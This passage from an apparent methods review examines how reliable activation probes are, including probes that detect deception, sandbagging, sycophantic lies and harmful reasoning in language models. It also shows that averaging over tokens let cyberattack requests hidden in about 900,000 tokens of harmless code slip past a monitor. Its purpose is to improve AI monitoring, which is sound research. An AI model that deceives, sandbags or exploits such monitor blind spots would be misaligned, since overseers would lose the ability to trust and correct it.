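|---|---|---|---|---|---|
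| Qwen2.5 | 4 | 0.8% | 0.012 | 0.008 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | 3.2% | 0.067 | 0.032 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3, reasoning template | 6 | 2.3% | 0.053 | 0.023 | 9.1 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | 13.1% | 0.263 | 0.131 | 2.1 |

(The coefficient for Qwen2.5 is 0.012 here and 0.018 above because Noël recalculated it under a slightly different convention to make the rows comparable.)

The model-by-prompt variance is larger than both the model variance and the model-by-item variance in every row, but the size of the gap varies greatly. OLMo-2's coefficient is more than 20 times that of Qwen2.5, and about ten prompt pairs would bring OLMo-2's to 0.80 without any assumption about published scores. Three to five degrees of freedom per series are too few to tell how much of this difference is real. The repeats therefore support the conclusion that one prompt pair is too few to rank the models of a series, but they do not support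 a general figure for the model's share.

The models within each row belong to one family and differ mainly in size, which may keep their scores close together. The model could account for a larger share of the variance if the models were less similar. Noël's analysis of seven models from three families found no sign of this, with an estimated variance between families of zero. The interaction between family and prompt pair accounted for 9.3% of the variance, so which prompt pairs gave high scores depended partly on the family. But three families are very few, and two of them used a different prompt format from Qwen2.5.

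The prompts are also a designed set, so a researcher who wrote 12 texts that were more alike would find a smaller model-by-prompt variance. Noël replies that the two published studies of model size, which used one prompt pair each, found correlations within the range from the 36 pairs. This shows that the set is no more extreme than what researchers use, but not that the 36 pairs are a representative sample. The exact variance therefore still depends on which texts Noël wrote.

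### How far the probe directions agree

Two prompt pairs could give a model different scores even if their probes use almost the same direction, for example because a small difference in direction changes the score a lot on a difficult test set. Noël therefore compared the directions themselves in ten models from four families, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

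Directions from the same prompt pair, computed on separate halves of the items, have a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different prompt pairs have an average cosine of 0.3749 (an angle of about 68 degrees). The gap remains when the activations come from the last token alone, with cosines of 0.9835 within a pair and 0.3520 across pairs, so it doesn't depend on averaging over all tokens, which include the framing text.

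Noël also divides the variance of the directions into a part that all prompt pairs share (27.3%), a part specific to the evaluation text (39.9%) and a part specific to the deployment text (31.5%). These shares suggest that the average cosine overstates the agreement. There are only 12 texts, so for any one prompt pair, five of the other 35 use the same evaluation text and five the same deployment text. Averaging over all 35 gives

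$$0.273 + \tfrac{5}{35}(0.399) + \tfrac{5}{35}(0.315) = 0.375$$

which is the cosine that Noël observed. Two prompt pairs with no text in common would then have a cosine of only about 0.27. That is still well above the value for two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions, which is close to zero, so the prompt pairs do pick up something in common.

The items, by contrast, hardly affect the direction. The direction from a single item has a cosine of 0.9925 with the direction from the full set. As in the deception study, the two classes contain exactly the same task text, so subtracting the class means cancels its contribution. Noël ran the same test on questions that Manek (2026) had released with another study of evaluation awareness. The surface form of those questions varies from item to item. The direction from one item had a cosine of just 0.138 with the full-set direction,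 and the directions from two halves of the set had a cosine of 0.931 with each other. Items therefore matter little for probes built on matched text, but this does not extend to every contrastive dataset.

Some prompt pairs produce probes that score answers similarly. Natarajan and colleagues correlated the scores that their deception probes gave to the same answers. The probes for six of the 16 types of deception, including evasion, forgery and white lies, formed a group with correlations between 0.84 and 0.97. Two other groups had average correlations of 0.53 and 0.59, and the probe for invented sources belonged to no group. Scores can be highly correlated even if the cosine between the probes' directions is low, since activations may vary mostly along a few dimensions that affect both scores. But when scores are highly correlated, as they are for evasion and white lies, combining the two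 prompt pairs adds less new information than combining pairs from different groups.

### Implementation choices that papers leave out

When Noël tried to reproduce a published evaluation-awareness probe, the description left four questions open:

- Which layers count when one looks for the highest score?
- Does the average over tokens include the start marker and blank tokens?
- Are long prompts cut off?
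- Which character ends a line in the prompt file?

Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure that all fit the description, and added the version as another factor in the analysis of the Qwen2.5 models. Version accounted for 27.5% of the total variance, more than any other component, including the model-by-prompt interaction. The coefficient was 0.526 with the version held fixed, and fell to 0.041 when the result also had to hold across versions. In a separate run with nine versions, the coefficient within a single version ranged from 0.048 to 0.477, so how reliably the probe ranks the models also depends on choices that the paper doesn't mention.

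In this project, Windows-style line endings left in a data file changed how the text split into tokens, and this alone reversed the sign of one of Noël's main results.

The 27.5% is much larger than the 3.3% that layer and token aggregation together accounted for on Gemma in the deception study, but the two studies varied different things. Natarajan and colleagues compared probes at three individual layers. Noël's versions change which layers a maximum is taken over. Adding layers can only raise a maximum or leave it unchanged, so this choice shifts all the scores in one direction. The versions also combine several changes, so we can't tell from the 27.5% which one matters most. Like the prompts, the versions are one researcher's selection, and another set of 12 might differ less.

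### Redrawn data and refitted probes

Neither of these ANOVAs measures how much a score would change if the researchers drew new training texts from the same source or retrained the probe from a different starting point. Goyal and colleagues measured both in a study of what an outside auditor needs in order to check an AI system. In one of the study's three experiments, the auditor trains a probe to detect lies by Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B or Qwen 72B. They varied how much of the model the probe can read (eight levels, from the text of the reply to activations at six depths), the number of labelled transcripts (seven levels, from 100 to 3,000) and the size of the probe (five levels). With four models, this makes 1,120 combinations.

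Each combination was run 64 times, with eight data seeds and eight refit seeds for each data seed. The data seed determines which statements are used for training and which for testing, which transcripts the auditor gets, and how the transcripts are split for choosing the probe's settings. The refit seed changes only the probe's starting weights and which units are randomly switched off during training. Refit seeds are nested within data seeds, so the eight probes that share a data seed all see the same texts.

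The 64 scores are therefore not 64 independent observations. If one data seed happens to put easy statements into the test set, all eight of its probes score well. To allow for this, Goyal and colleagues first average the eight refits for each data seed and then calculate a 95% confidence interval from the eight averages:

$$\bar{x} \pm t_{0.975,\,7}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{8}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the eight averages and $t_{0.975,7}$ is about 2.36. An interval that treated all 64 runs as independent would be narrower by a median factor of 2.1 over the 1,120 combinations.

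How much wider the correct interval is than the naive one depends on where the noise comes from. If redrawing the data had no effect and all the variation came from refitting, the correct interval would be only about 1.2 times as wide, because it has fewer degrees of freedom. If all eight refits gave identical scores, it would be about 3.5 times as wide. The median ratio of 2.1 lies between these extremes, which fits the median standard deviations of 0.0071 across data seeds and 0.0081 across refit seeds.

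Most of these probes are fairly stable. On average, access to the activations nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13, far more than either kind of noise. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less, too little to detect reliably in a single run. Small probes with little data are much less stable. For the smallest probe on Qwen, with 100 transcripts and one layer of activations, the standard deviation across refits was 0.131.

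Refit noise also makes it risky to report the best run. The contour plots in the paper show the highest test score among the 64 runs. With 3,000 transcripts and a small probe that reads only the text of Mistral's replies, the highest AUROC was 0.806 and the mean was 0.777. Researchers can avoid refit noise by using logistic regression, which gives the same result every time on the same data. Goyal and colleagues fitted it for comparison, and it performed about as well as their best neural probes in almost every case.

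The data seeds only reshuffle statements and transcripts from a single benchmark setting, so they do not measure the effect of a new data source. That effect can be far larger. The same probes' average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies absent from their training data.

### Why the shares are not comparable

Natarajan et al. and Noël studied different concepts in different models, and both found that the prompt pair affects the score much more than the texts it is combined with. Their percentages are harder to compare because they measure different things, and a single study could find both. The 70.6% is the prompt pair's share of the variation among probes on one model. The 0.8% is the model's share of the variation among scores that Noël computed with one method for finding the direction and one rule for picking the layer.

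Even the prompt pair's share of the variance would not mean the same thing in the two studies, because they use different scores. If a prompt pair makes the probe rank the answers the wrong way round, an ordinary AUROC drops, but Noël's statistic does not change. Taking the best layer can also hide differences between prompt pairs, because two pairs that work best at different layers can get the same score. The estimates also differ, because Natarajan and colleagues report the shares of variance that their factors explained in one set of probes, while Noël estimates variance components for a wider population of prompts and items.

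The choice of levels can change a share even within one dataset. Goyal and colleagues do not report variance shares, but one can calculate them from the mean AUROCs in their paper. For the largest probes with 3,000 transcripts, there are 32 means, one for each of the four models at each of the eight levels of access:

| Levels of access included | Access | Model | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 85% | 6% | 9% |
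| Only the six with activations | 19% | 65% | 16% |

The two levels without activations produce most of the variation because their scores are much lower than the rest. Removing them raises the model's share of the variation from 6% to 65%, although the remaining scores are unchanged. Depending on which row they quoted, an author could argue that the model hardly matters or that it matters most.

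Similarly, the answer to whether the probe or the data matters more depends on how one classifies the prompt pair. It counts as probe construction here, but one could also count it as data, and with the shares from the deception study, the two classifications give opposite results:

| | Construction, Gemma | Data, Gemma | Construction, Llama | Data, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt pair counted as construction | 73.9% | 2.5% | 77.1% | 4.5% |
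| Prompt pair counted as data | 3.3% | 73.1% | 6.1% | 75.5% |

Natarajan and colleagues write that the prompt matters far more than the training data, which is true if "training data" means the factual statements. If the instructions also count as training data, one could cite the same ANOVA as evidence that training data matter most. Both definitions cover only the texts used to build the probe. The ANOVA had no factor for the test benchmark, so it doesn't measure how much of the variation in probe scores comes from the choice of test texts.

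## Experiments that vary how the probe is built

The prompt pair accounted for about 70% of the variance among the deception probes in the previous section. Whoever builds a probe also chooses a classifier, the features it reads, the number of labelled examples, a rule for combining tokens and the training settings. Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych reported in 2020 that the type of classifier and the size of the training set could change probing results for sentence embeddings, sometimes substantially. Most later experiments change one or two of these choices and keep the rest fixed, which makes it easier to see why a score changes.

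### The direction of a linear probe

Every linear probe computes a weighted sum, so two linear probes on the same activations can differ in AUROC only because they use different directions. The difference of class means ignores how much the activations vary within each class. Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated dimensions and are normally distributed within each class. The class means differ by 2 on the first dimension and by 1 on the second, while the standard deviation within each class is 4 on the first and 0.5 on the second. The difference of means puts most of its weight on the first dimension, where the classes overlap heavily, and its AUROC is 0.67. The Fisher discriminant divides each difference by the variance within the classes, so it relies mainly on the second dimension, and its AUROC is 0.93.

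In real activations the dimensions are also correlated, and the Fisher discriminant corrects for this with the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix $\Sigma_W$. That inverse does not exist if there are fewer examples than dimensions, as is common in probing. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore add a constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal, which gives a whole family of directions:

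$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of means. When $\lambda$ is very large, the covariance has almost no effect and the probe's direction is close to the difference of means. A smaller $\lambda$ corrects more strongly for the covariance. If there are too few examples and $\lambda$ approaches zero, the probe uses only directions in which the training texts of each class happen not to vary. Every training text of a class then gets the same score, which looks like perfect separation but depends heavily on the sample.

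Sadeghi and Becker computed 13 members of this family, plus the difference of means, in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. One set of probes separated true from false answers, and another separated positive from negative reviews. In all six combinations of model and concept, the AUROC peaked when $\lambda$ was close to the average within-class variance per dimension. It was 0.96 to 0.98 there, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Within each combination, the activations and training texts were identical, so the gap came from the formula for the direction alone.

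These held-out texts came from the same datasets as the training texts, which favours a probe that has learned how the activations vary in those datasets. A direction with a high AUROC is also not necessarily the best one for changing the model's behaviour. When the researchers added the truthfulness directions to the activations, the best probe's direction shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did, when both had the same side effect on unrelated text.

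The effect of a given $\lambda$ depends on the model. The average within-class variance per dimension was about 0.01 in Llama but 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma, so setting $\lambda = 1$ would give nearly the difference of means in Llama and a strong covariance correction in Gemma.

Standardising the activations has a similar effect to changing $\lambda$. If a researcher divides each dimension by its standard deviation and then takes the difference of means, the probe weights each original dimension by its difference in means divided by its variance. This corrects for unequal variances but not for correlations. In the two-dimensional example, it would raise the AUROC of the difference of means from 0.67 to 0.92, almost as high as the Fisher discriminant's. Two papers that report a "difference of means" may therefore have used quite different directions.

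Logistic regression may find a direction outside this family. With plenty of data and normally distributed classes that share a covariance matrix, it finds the same direction as the Fisher discriminant. But with fewer examples than dimensions, some direction almost always separates the training classes perfectly. Larger weights along such a direction keep improving the fit, so without a penalty the weights grow indefinitely and their direction approaches the one with the widest gap between the classes. That maximum-margin direction depends on the few training texts nearest the boundary, whereas the family above depends on the means and covariance of all the training texts. A penalty stops the growth earlier, so the probe's final direction depends on the penalty's strength. Sadeghi and Becker therefore limit their conclusions to directions computed by the formula.

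### Features

A probe can read quantities derived from the activations instead of the activations themselves. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 such features in probes that predict whether a language model has answered a question correctly. The study used seven datasets with three answer formats: short answer, yes or no, and multiple choice. The researchers used linear probes in the main comparison and tested each one on its own dataset, on others with the same answer format, and on others with a different format.

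| Feature | Same dataset | Other dataset, same format | Other format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, mean over tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Residual stream, last token of last layer | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Covariance determinant | 0.529 | 0.717 | 0.661 |

The lookback ratio has one value per attention head, which compares the head's attention to the prompt with its attention to the answer so far. It ranked second of the 19 features on the same dataset and twelfth on other formats. Internal variance, which rose from seventh to first, has three numbers. Two describe how much the model's activations differ from layer to layer, and the third is the entropy of its next-token predictions, which measures their uncertainty. A linear probe on three numbers has three weights and an intercept,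 so it is far less able to learn the peculiarities of one dataset than a probe with thousands of weights.

The first column averages five models, while the other two come from Qwen3 8B alone, so transfer does not fully explain the change in ranking. When Srey and colleagues repeated the transfer test on Gemma 3 12B, the residual-stream and attention features again lost much of their advantage, but the order of the individual features changed considerably. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using compact features in general under transfer than for using internal variance in particular.

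Probes on the covariance determinant appear to work better on unfamiliar datasets than on the one they were trained on. The determinant is a single number, so a linear probe can learn only a threshold and whether high values mean "correct" or "incorrect". Its AUROC on a given test set can therefore take only two values, which add up to 1 (apart from an exact tie at 0.5). If the determinant is only weakly related to correctness, a small training split can easily give the probe the wrong sign. Srey and colleagues found that probes trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same test answers in nearly opposite orders. They attribute the apparent gain to this instability, not to any benefit from transfer.

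Probing more layers added little in these studies. A probe on the residual streams of all layers scored 0.809 on its own dataset, slightly less than a probe on the last layer alone. Sadeghi and Becker tried ten depths and found that the layer they had picked in advance, a little before the middle, was within 0.004 of the best AUROC in each model. That figure is an average over three concepts, so the choice of layer could matter more for a single concept.

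### Classifier capacity and the number of labels

A nonlinear classifier can represent patterns that a linear one cannot, but it can also fit regularities that exist only in the training data. Srey and colleagues compared the linear probe on Qwen3 8B with a multi-layer perceptron of 32 hidden units and with a small convolutional network. The nonlinear probes improved the results for some of the weaker features, especially those with only one or a few numbers, but hardly changed the results for the residual stream and attention. They generally did worse on transfer.

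A second experiment reports results for one feature, the last token of the last layer. The researchers had Qwen write about people, books, cities and other subjects, split the texts into individual factual claims and trained probes to tell which claims were correct. They trained the probes only on claims from one set of biographies, then tested them on held-out claims from that set and on claims from eight other sets.

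| Probe | Training claims | AUROC, same biographies | Mean AUROC, eight other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 64 | 0.648 | 0.581 |
| Linear | 128 | 0.724 | 0.608 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 128 | 0.737 | 0.572 |
| Linear | 256 | 0.782 | 0.620 |

With 128 claims, the perceptron scored slightly higher than the other classifier on the biographies it was trained on, but lower on all eight other sets. The differences on individual sets are often about as large as their uncertainty, but all eight are in the same direction. A researcher who chose between the two classifiers by the usual held-out score would have picked the perceptron, even though it transferred less well.

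In the same table, extra labels helped more on the biographies, where going from 64 to 256 claims raised the AUROC by 0.133, than on the other sets, where it rose by 0.038. On the seven question-answering datasets, the probes' AUROC rose quickly up to about 128 to 256 examples and modestly after that. This range is not a general limit, since the AUROC on the biographies was still rising at 256. It applies best to features that already separate the classes well, such as the residual stream at the last token. More labels also cannot teach a probe about variation that is missing from the training source.

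### Token aggregation

Averaging over tokens reduces noise if many tokens carry the concept, but it dilutes the signal if only a few do. Taking the highest token score preserves a signal that appears in only a few tokens, but the highest score tends to rise with the length of the text, even if the text contains nothing relevant. If token scores were independent normal noise, the expected maximum would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for 100 tokens and 4.8 for 900,000. A probe on the last token avoids both problems but depends on whether the model has gathered the relevant information there.

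*POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 aggregation rules on 17 concepts, such as academic tone and hedging, in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. A software fault made one rule identical to plain averaging, so there were effectively 18. Most passages had between 300 and 500 tokens. The best rule, one of several that use windows of tokens, reached an average AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the last token.

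The difference of 0.016 is small because many of the concepts were too easy or too hard to separate the rules. On six concepts every rule scored above 0.90, and on several others even the best rules were close to chance. On six concepts of medium difficulty, the best rule scored 0.042 to 0.113 higher than the last token in each model. Even if each of these gaps were only 0.042, they would account for 93% of the total difference, so on the other 11 concepts the two rules must have been nearly tied on average, or the last token slightly ahead.

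Agarwal concludes that the method for constructing the concept direction matters more than aggregation, because switching between the difference of means and a related method changed the AUROC by 0.15, compared with 0.016 for aggregation. But 0.016 is the gap between the best aggregation rule and one popular rule, not the range over all 19 rules. Some rules did much worse than the last token, including the first token, which in these models cannot contain any information about the words after it. Aggregation would look more important if the best rule were compared with one of those.

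In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's written reasoning whether its final answer would be harmful. Over 28 combinations of model and training data, the average AUROC was 0.720 when the probe used only the last token, compared with 0.913 for averaging over the tokens and 0.925 for taking the maximum. The last token was worse than both alternatives in every combination. Its probe score also changed by an average of 0.26, on a scale from 0 to 1, from one token to the next, so the result depended heavily on where the reasoning stopped.

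Averaging and the maximum differ only slightly overall, but they differ more for particular combinations of model and training data. For Gemma 4 12B with one type of training data, averaging scored 0.953 and the maximum 0.862. For Qwen3 32B with another type, averaging scored 0.855 and the maximum 0.970.

Sadeghi and Becker found the opposite ranking, with the last token ahead of the maximum for both concepts in all three models. A plausible explanation is that they probed complete answers and reviews, where attention could gather information about the whole text at the final token, while the last token of a long chain of reasoning may belong to an unimportant phrase. The classifiers also differed, so comparing the two studies does not isolate the effect of the texts.

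Averaging over all tokens can dilute a short signal severely in very long texts. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then hid such requests in large amounts of harmless code. The long prompts could have around 900,000 tokens, so a request of 100 tokens would make up about 0.01% of the average. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of these attacks. A linear probe trained in the same way, but scored by the maximum of a moving average over tokens, missed only 1.7%. However, the false alarm rate rose from 0.5% to 13.6% on long harmless prompts and from 8% to 75% on harmless conversations about security.

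A probe that took weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and kept the highest average missed 3.0% of the long attacks and falsely flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts. The researchers set every probe's threshold on short prompts, so some of the errors could come from a shift in scores that affected all long prompts alike. Such a shift would leave the AUROC unchanged.

The aggregation rule can also determine whether another change helps or hurts. In an experiment on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the experimenter trained logistic probes on 287 honest and deceptive role-playing responses and tested them on 912 responses to multiple-choice questions, some of which were sandbagging. One probe averaged the activations over the full response, the other over its last four tokens. The experimenter then replaced each test response with a fixed sentence stating only the chosen answer and scored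 it again with the same probes.

| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The experimenter later discovered that the code had mishandled some role-playing examples in the training data. These examples already contained the start of the assistant's reply, but the code had presented the rest as a new reply instead of a continuation. After the experimenter corrected this and retrained both probes, the template raised the AUROC by 0.201 with full-response averaging and lowered it by 0.194 with the last four tokens. The difference between the two changes fell only from 0.400 to 0.395, so the main result still held.

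The correction did not settle why the template had these effects. The template changed the format and length of the responses and also removed the reasoning that the original labels came from, so it is unclear what a correct score on the shortened responses would mean. With the template, both probes ranked honest answers above deceptive ones more often than not, so neither worked as a deception detector. The opposite effects also come from a single model, and in exploratory tests on Gemma 2 9B, the template hardly changed the AUROC under full-response averaging.

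### Training setup and arithmetic

Even after choosing a type of classifier, a researcher can get a poor score because training stopped too early or used unsuitable settings. Kramár and colleagues also tested their probes on public classification datasets with the base version of Gemma 2 9B. Their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814. Logistic regression, which is also a linear classifier, had reached 0.944 in an earlier study by a team that included two of the same researchers. (One table in the Gemini paper gives 0.951 instead.)

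The gap between the linear probe and logistic regression was mainly on ethics questions. On the virtue ethics dataset, for example, the linear probe scored 0.67 and logistic regression 0.99. On three datasets about news topics, their scores were within 0.02 of each other. Logistic regression's high scores show that a linear classifier can separate the classes in the ethics datasets, so the linear probe's low scores do not mean that the information is missing or requires a nonlinear probe.

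Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings that they had tuned for probes with at least 10 to 100 times as many parameters. Their standard procedure used 1,000 steps of the optimiser AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0001. AdamW usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate in each step, so a weight could move by only about 0.1 over the whole run. Depending on the scale of the activations, this could leave a linear probe well short of its best weights. This explanation is plausible, but they did not report testing it by retraining the linear probe with other settings, and the logistic regression may have differed in other ways, such as token aggregation.

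The weak linear probe also affects their comparison between architectures. On the public datasets, the best architecture beat the linear probe by 0.109 AUROC, while picking the best of 100 random seeds gained only 0.011 on average. They conclude that researchers should put more effort into the architecture than the seed. But part of the 0.109 comes from poor training of the linear probe. A probe design found by automated search beat the logistic regression baseline by only 0.031 on average. That is still more than the gain from choosing a seed, but less than a third of the original gap. The same problem could have inflated the advantage of complex probes in the cyberattack experiments, where the linear probe came from the same training system.

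Rounding can push a probe's AUROC towards chance even if the probe's weights are good. Bfloat16, a 16-bit number format widely used for language models, has only about eight binary digits of precision, so between 128 and 256 it can represent only whole numbers. Suppose a probe gives every honest answer a score of 200.1 and every deceptive answer 200.4. With 32-bit numbers, the AUROC is 1.0. In bfloat16, all the scores become 200, so every pair is tied and the AUROC is 0.5. Adding the same constant to every score normally doesn't affect the AUROC, but here the scores share a constant of about 200, which is large enough for rounding to erase the differences between them. Subtracting the mean activation first, or calculating the scores with 32-bit numbers, avoids the problem.

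### What one-factor experiments miss

Researchers often start from a standard recipe and change one part at a time. The template experiment shows how this can fail. The standard here is averaging over all tokens of the original responses, which gives an AUROC of 0.221. Switching to the last four tokens adds 0.356, and switching to the template adds 0.207. If the two effects were independent, making both changes would give 0.784. The measured AUROC was 0.385, lower than after either change alone.

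Averaging the template's effect over the two aggregation rules would not help either, because the two effects nearly cancel and leave an average of less than 0.01. In an ANOVA of the four scores, the template accounts for 0.1% of the variation, the aggregation rule for 38% and the interaction between them for 62%.

An experiment that varies one choice also requires deciding where to fix the others. For each model, Agarwal selected the layer where plain averaging worked best, then compared all the aggregation rules at that layer. This avoids choosing the layer to suit whichever rule wins, but using the last token might have worked better at another layer. Finding out which rule works best when each is properly tuned would require choosing the layer separately for each rule, using data outside the test set.

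Agarwal reports that results at different layers agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.961 to 0.990. But these correlations cover all combinations of concept and rule. Probes were nearly perfect on some concepts and close to chance on others at every layer, so the correlations would be high even if the order of the rules within a concept changed between layers. The last token could therefore still have done better at another layer.

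Srey and colleagues tested each feature with each classifier, which showed that nonlinear probes help weak features more than strong ones. However, they made that comparison on one model and varied the number of labels separately. Their results do not show whether the perceptron's disadvantage on new data would shrink with thousands of labels or be the same in another model.

Testing every combination of choices takes more computation than changing one choice at a time from a standard recipe, but not always much more. With two options for each of four choices, it takes 16 probes instead of five. Once researchers have stored the activations, they can refit classifiers and try other aggregation rules without running the language model again, but a new prompt pair or set of texts requires new activations.

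## Experiments that vary where the data come from

Srey and colleagues' probes usually scored lower on unfamiliar datasets. A new dataset can differ from the old one in topic, writing style, author, labelling method and the mix of examples in each class, so the drop alone doesn't show which difference caused it. Some researchers have therefore changed one of these at a time, or measured how much the datasets differ and related that to the scores.

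### Style, specialty and corpus in medical questions

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to tell correct from incorrect answers to medical exam questions. They took 500 questions from MedQA, which follows the US licensing exam, and paired each with its correct answer and one wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote every pair in four styles, or registers: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a clinician's abbreviated notes and informal internet English.

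The probe, a logistic regression, learned from the textbook versions of 400 questions. The other 100 questions served as the test set in all four registers, so the style changed while the medical facts stayed the same. To test a change of specialty, the researchers trained probes on seven of 15 specialties and tested them on the other eight. For a change of corpus, they applied the textbook probe to MMLU-medical and to MedMCQA, a collection of Indian entrance exam questions. The average AUROC on textbook questions was 0.775 over four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and each change lowered it:

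| What changed | Average change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Specialty | −0.031 |
| Register | −0.095 |
| Corpus, to MMLU-medical | −0.12 |
| Corpus, to MedMCQA | −0.21 |

The comparison favours the registers, because the researchers used the test questions to pick the best layer for each register but kept the MedQA layer for the other corpora. Under three rules for picking the layer, the register gap ranged from 0.080 to 0.160. Even 0.160 is well below the drop on MedMCQA, but it is larger than the drop on MMLU-medical, so a new corpus does not always cause a larger drop than a new style.

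The average AUROC still varied by specialty, from 0.710 for rheumatology to 0.859 for nephrology. A probe's score can therefore depend heavily on which specialty supplies the test questions, even if the probe works almost as well on specialties it was not trained on.

Mishra and colleagues tried to explain the large drop on MedMCQA by elimination. They had Claude rewrite 100 of its questions as short patient cases like those in MedQA, with the answers unchanged, and the AUROC barely changed (0.559, compared with 0.561 for the originals). They also ruled out topic and style, because the specialty and register effects add up to at most 0.149. The remaining explanation is how the exam writers constructed the questions, most plausibly how they wrote the wrong answers.

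This argument assumes that the effects of topic and style don't reinforce each other. The drop of 0.21 is also between scores on two different exams, so it includes any difference in how hard the exams are to probe. But a probe trained on MedMCQA scored only 0.607 on MedQA, compared with 0.775 for the probe trained on MedQA, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

Training on more varied texts closed part of the register gap. Training on an equal mix of all four registers raised the AUROC on the three non-textbook registers by an average of 0.061 and lowered it on textbook questions by at most 0.03.

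### Author and domain

The probed models wrote none of the medical texts, but the experiment does vary the author. When Gemini 3 Flash rewrote the texts instead of Claude, the register gap was 0.079, so the gap does not depend much on how one model writes each style. Mishra and colleagues also tested the probe on 84 questions posted online by members of the public. The AUROC was 0.695 on Qwen2.5 7B and 0.680 on Llama 3 8B, similar to the scores on Claude's informal versions, but only 0.606 and 0.542 on the two smaller Gemma models. The online questions differ from exam questions in more than their author, so the lower scores could have other causes.

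Kirch, Dower and colleagues (2026) compared on-policy and off-policy training data in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*. Their on-policy responses included some that the model gave naturally, some that it gave under an incentive and some that a prompt had asked for. The effect of the response source varied among the eight behaviours they studied, but a change of domain lowered the scores more. They conclude that off-policy examples from the right domain are a better choice than on-policy examples from another domain.

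The data in Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, vary in both author and domain. The researchers trained probes on five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. Gemini 3 Pro wrote all but the ethical ones, which came from an existing dataset. The probed model was Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and the researchers also tested the probes on three groups of deception datasets:

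- Earlier honesty benchmarks, such as insider trading and sandbagging, contain the model's own answers.
- The sycophancy set also contains the model's own answers. The researchers asked the model a science question, then asked again after a user had claimed expertise and named a preferred answer. If the model switched to that answer, they counted it as a lie. In the honest cases, the user preferred a different answer and the model kept its original one.
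- The expectation-inverted set combines ready-made true and false statements with the instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement goes against the instruction, so the researchers counted it as the lie.

Probes trained on one kind of statement worked well on the other four kinds and on most of the honesty benchmarks, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. One of these two datasets was on-policy and the other off-policy, and the probes succeeded on several other on-policy datasets, so authorship alone cannot explain the results. Its separate effect remains unknown because no two of these datasets differ only in their author.

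The expectation-inverted results depend on how a lie is defined. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted set scored about 0.28 on the ordinary true and false statements, so it had learned something related to literal truth, but with the sign reversed by the labels.

### Transfer and shared concepts

A probe can fail to transfer between two datasets even if the model represents the concept the same way in both, because the probe may have learned a mixture of a general direction and features that exist only in its training data. Ying and colleagues found support for this when they trained one probe on all their datasets together. On each dataset, it did about as well as the best probe trained on a single dataset. They conclude that the model has general truth directions as well as specific ones, and that training on one dataset often fails to find the general ones.

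However, this joint probe was trained on examples from every dataset. Llama's residual stream has 8,192 dimensions, enough for a linear probe to add up several unrelated directions, one for each dataset, and score well on all of them. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility, partly because of an experiment in which they added truth directions to Llama 3.1 8B's computation. Most of the dataset-specific directions strengthened the model's preference for correct answers, while the general direction slightly weakened it. A stronger test of generality is to train a probe on many sources and test it on one left out of training.

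In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) ran this kind of test on 6,049 essays by language learners, drawn from nine corpora in seven languages. Their probes predicted each essay's proficiency level from the activations of seven embedding models. They measured performance by quadratic weighted kappa, which compares predicted with assigned levels and penalises large errors more than small ones. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

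| | Corpora seen in training | Corpus left out |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, average | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Text length, sentence length and word length only | 0.446 | 0.336 |

The probes lost about a third of their score. The classifier that used only three simple length measures lost a quarter, so part of the drop probably comes from the corpora and has little to do with activations. One reason may be that the corpora have very different distributions of levels. Of the 806 Italian essays, 775 are at A2 or B1, while 373 of the 488 essays in one English corpus are at B2 or above. A probe that recognises the corpus can use its distribution of levels to make better guesses, but only for corpora it has seen.

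The corpora also label proficiency differently. One uses the average of three raters, another converts pairwise rankings by 37 judges into levels, and a third uses the level of the course that the learner attended. A probe that predicted one kind of label perfectly would still make errors on the others. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these probes do not give reliable levels for a new corpus, but weaker evidence that the models lack a general representation of proficiency, because the labels may not measure exactly the same thing.

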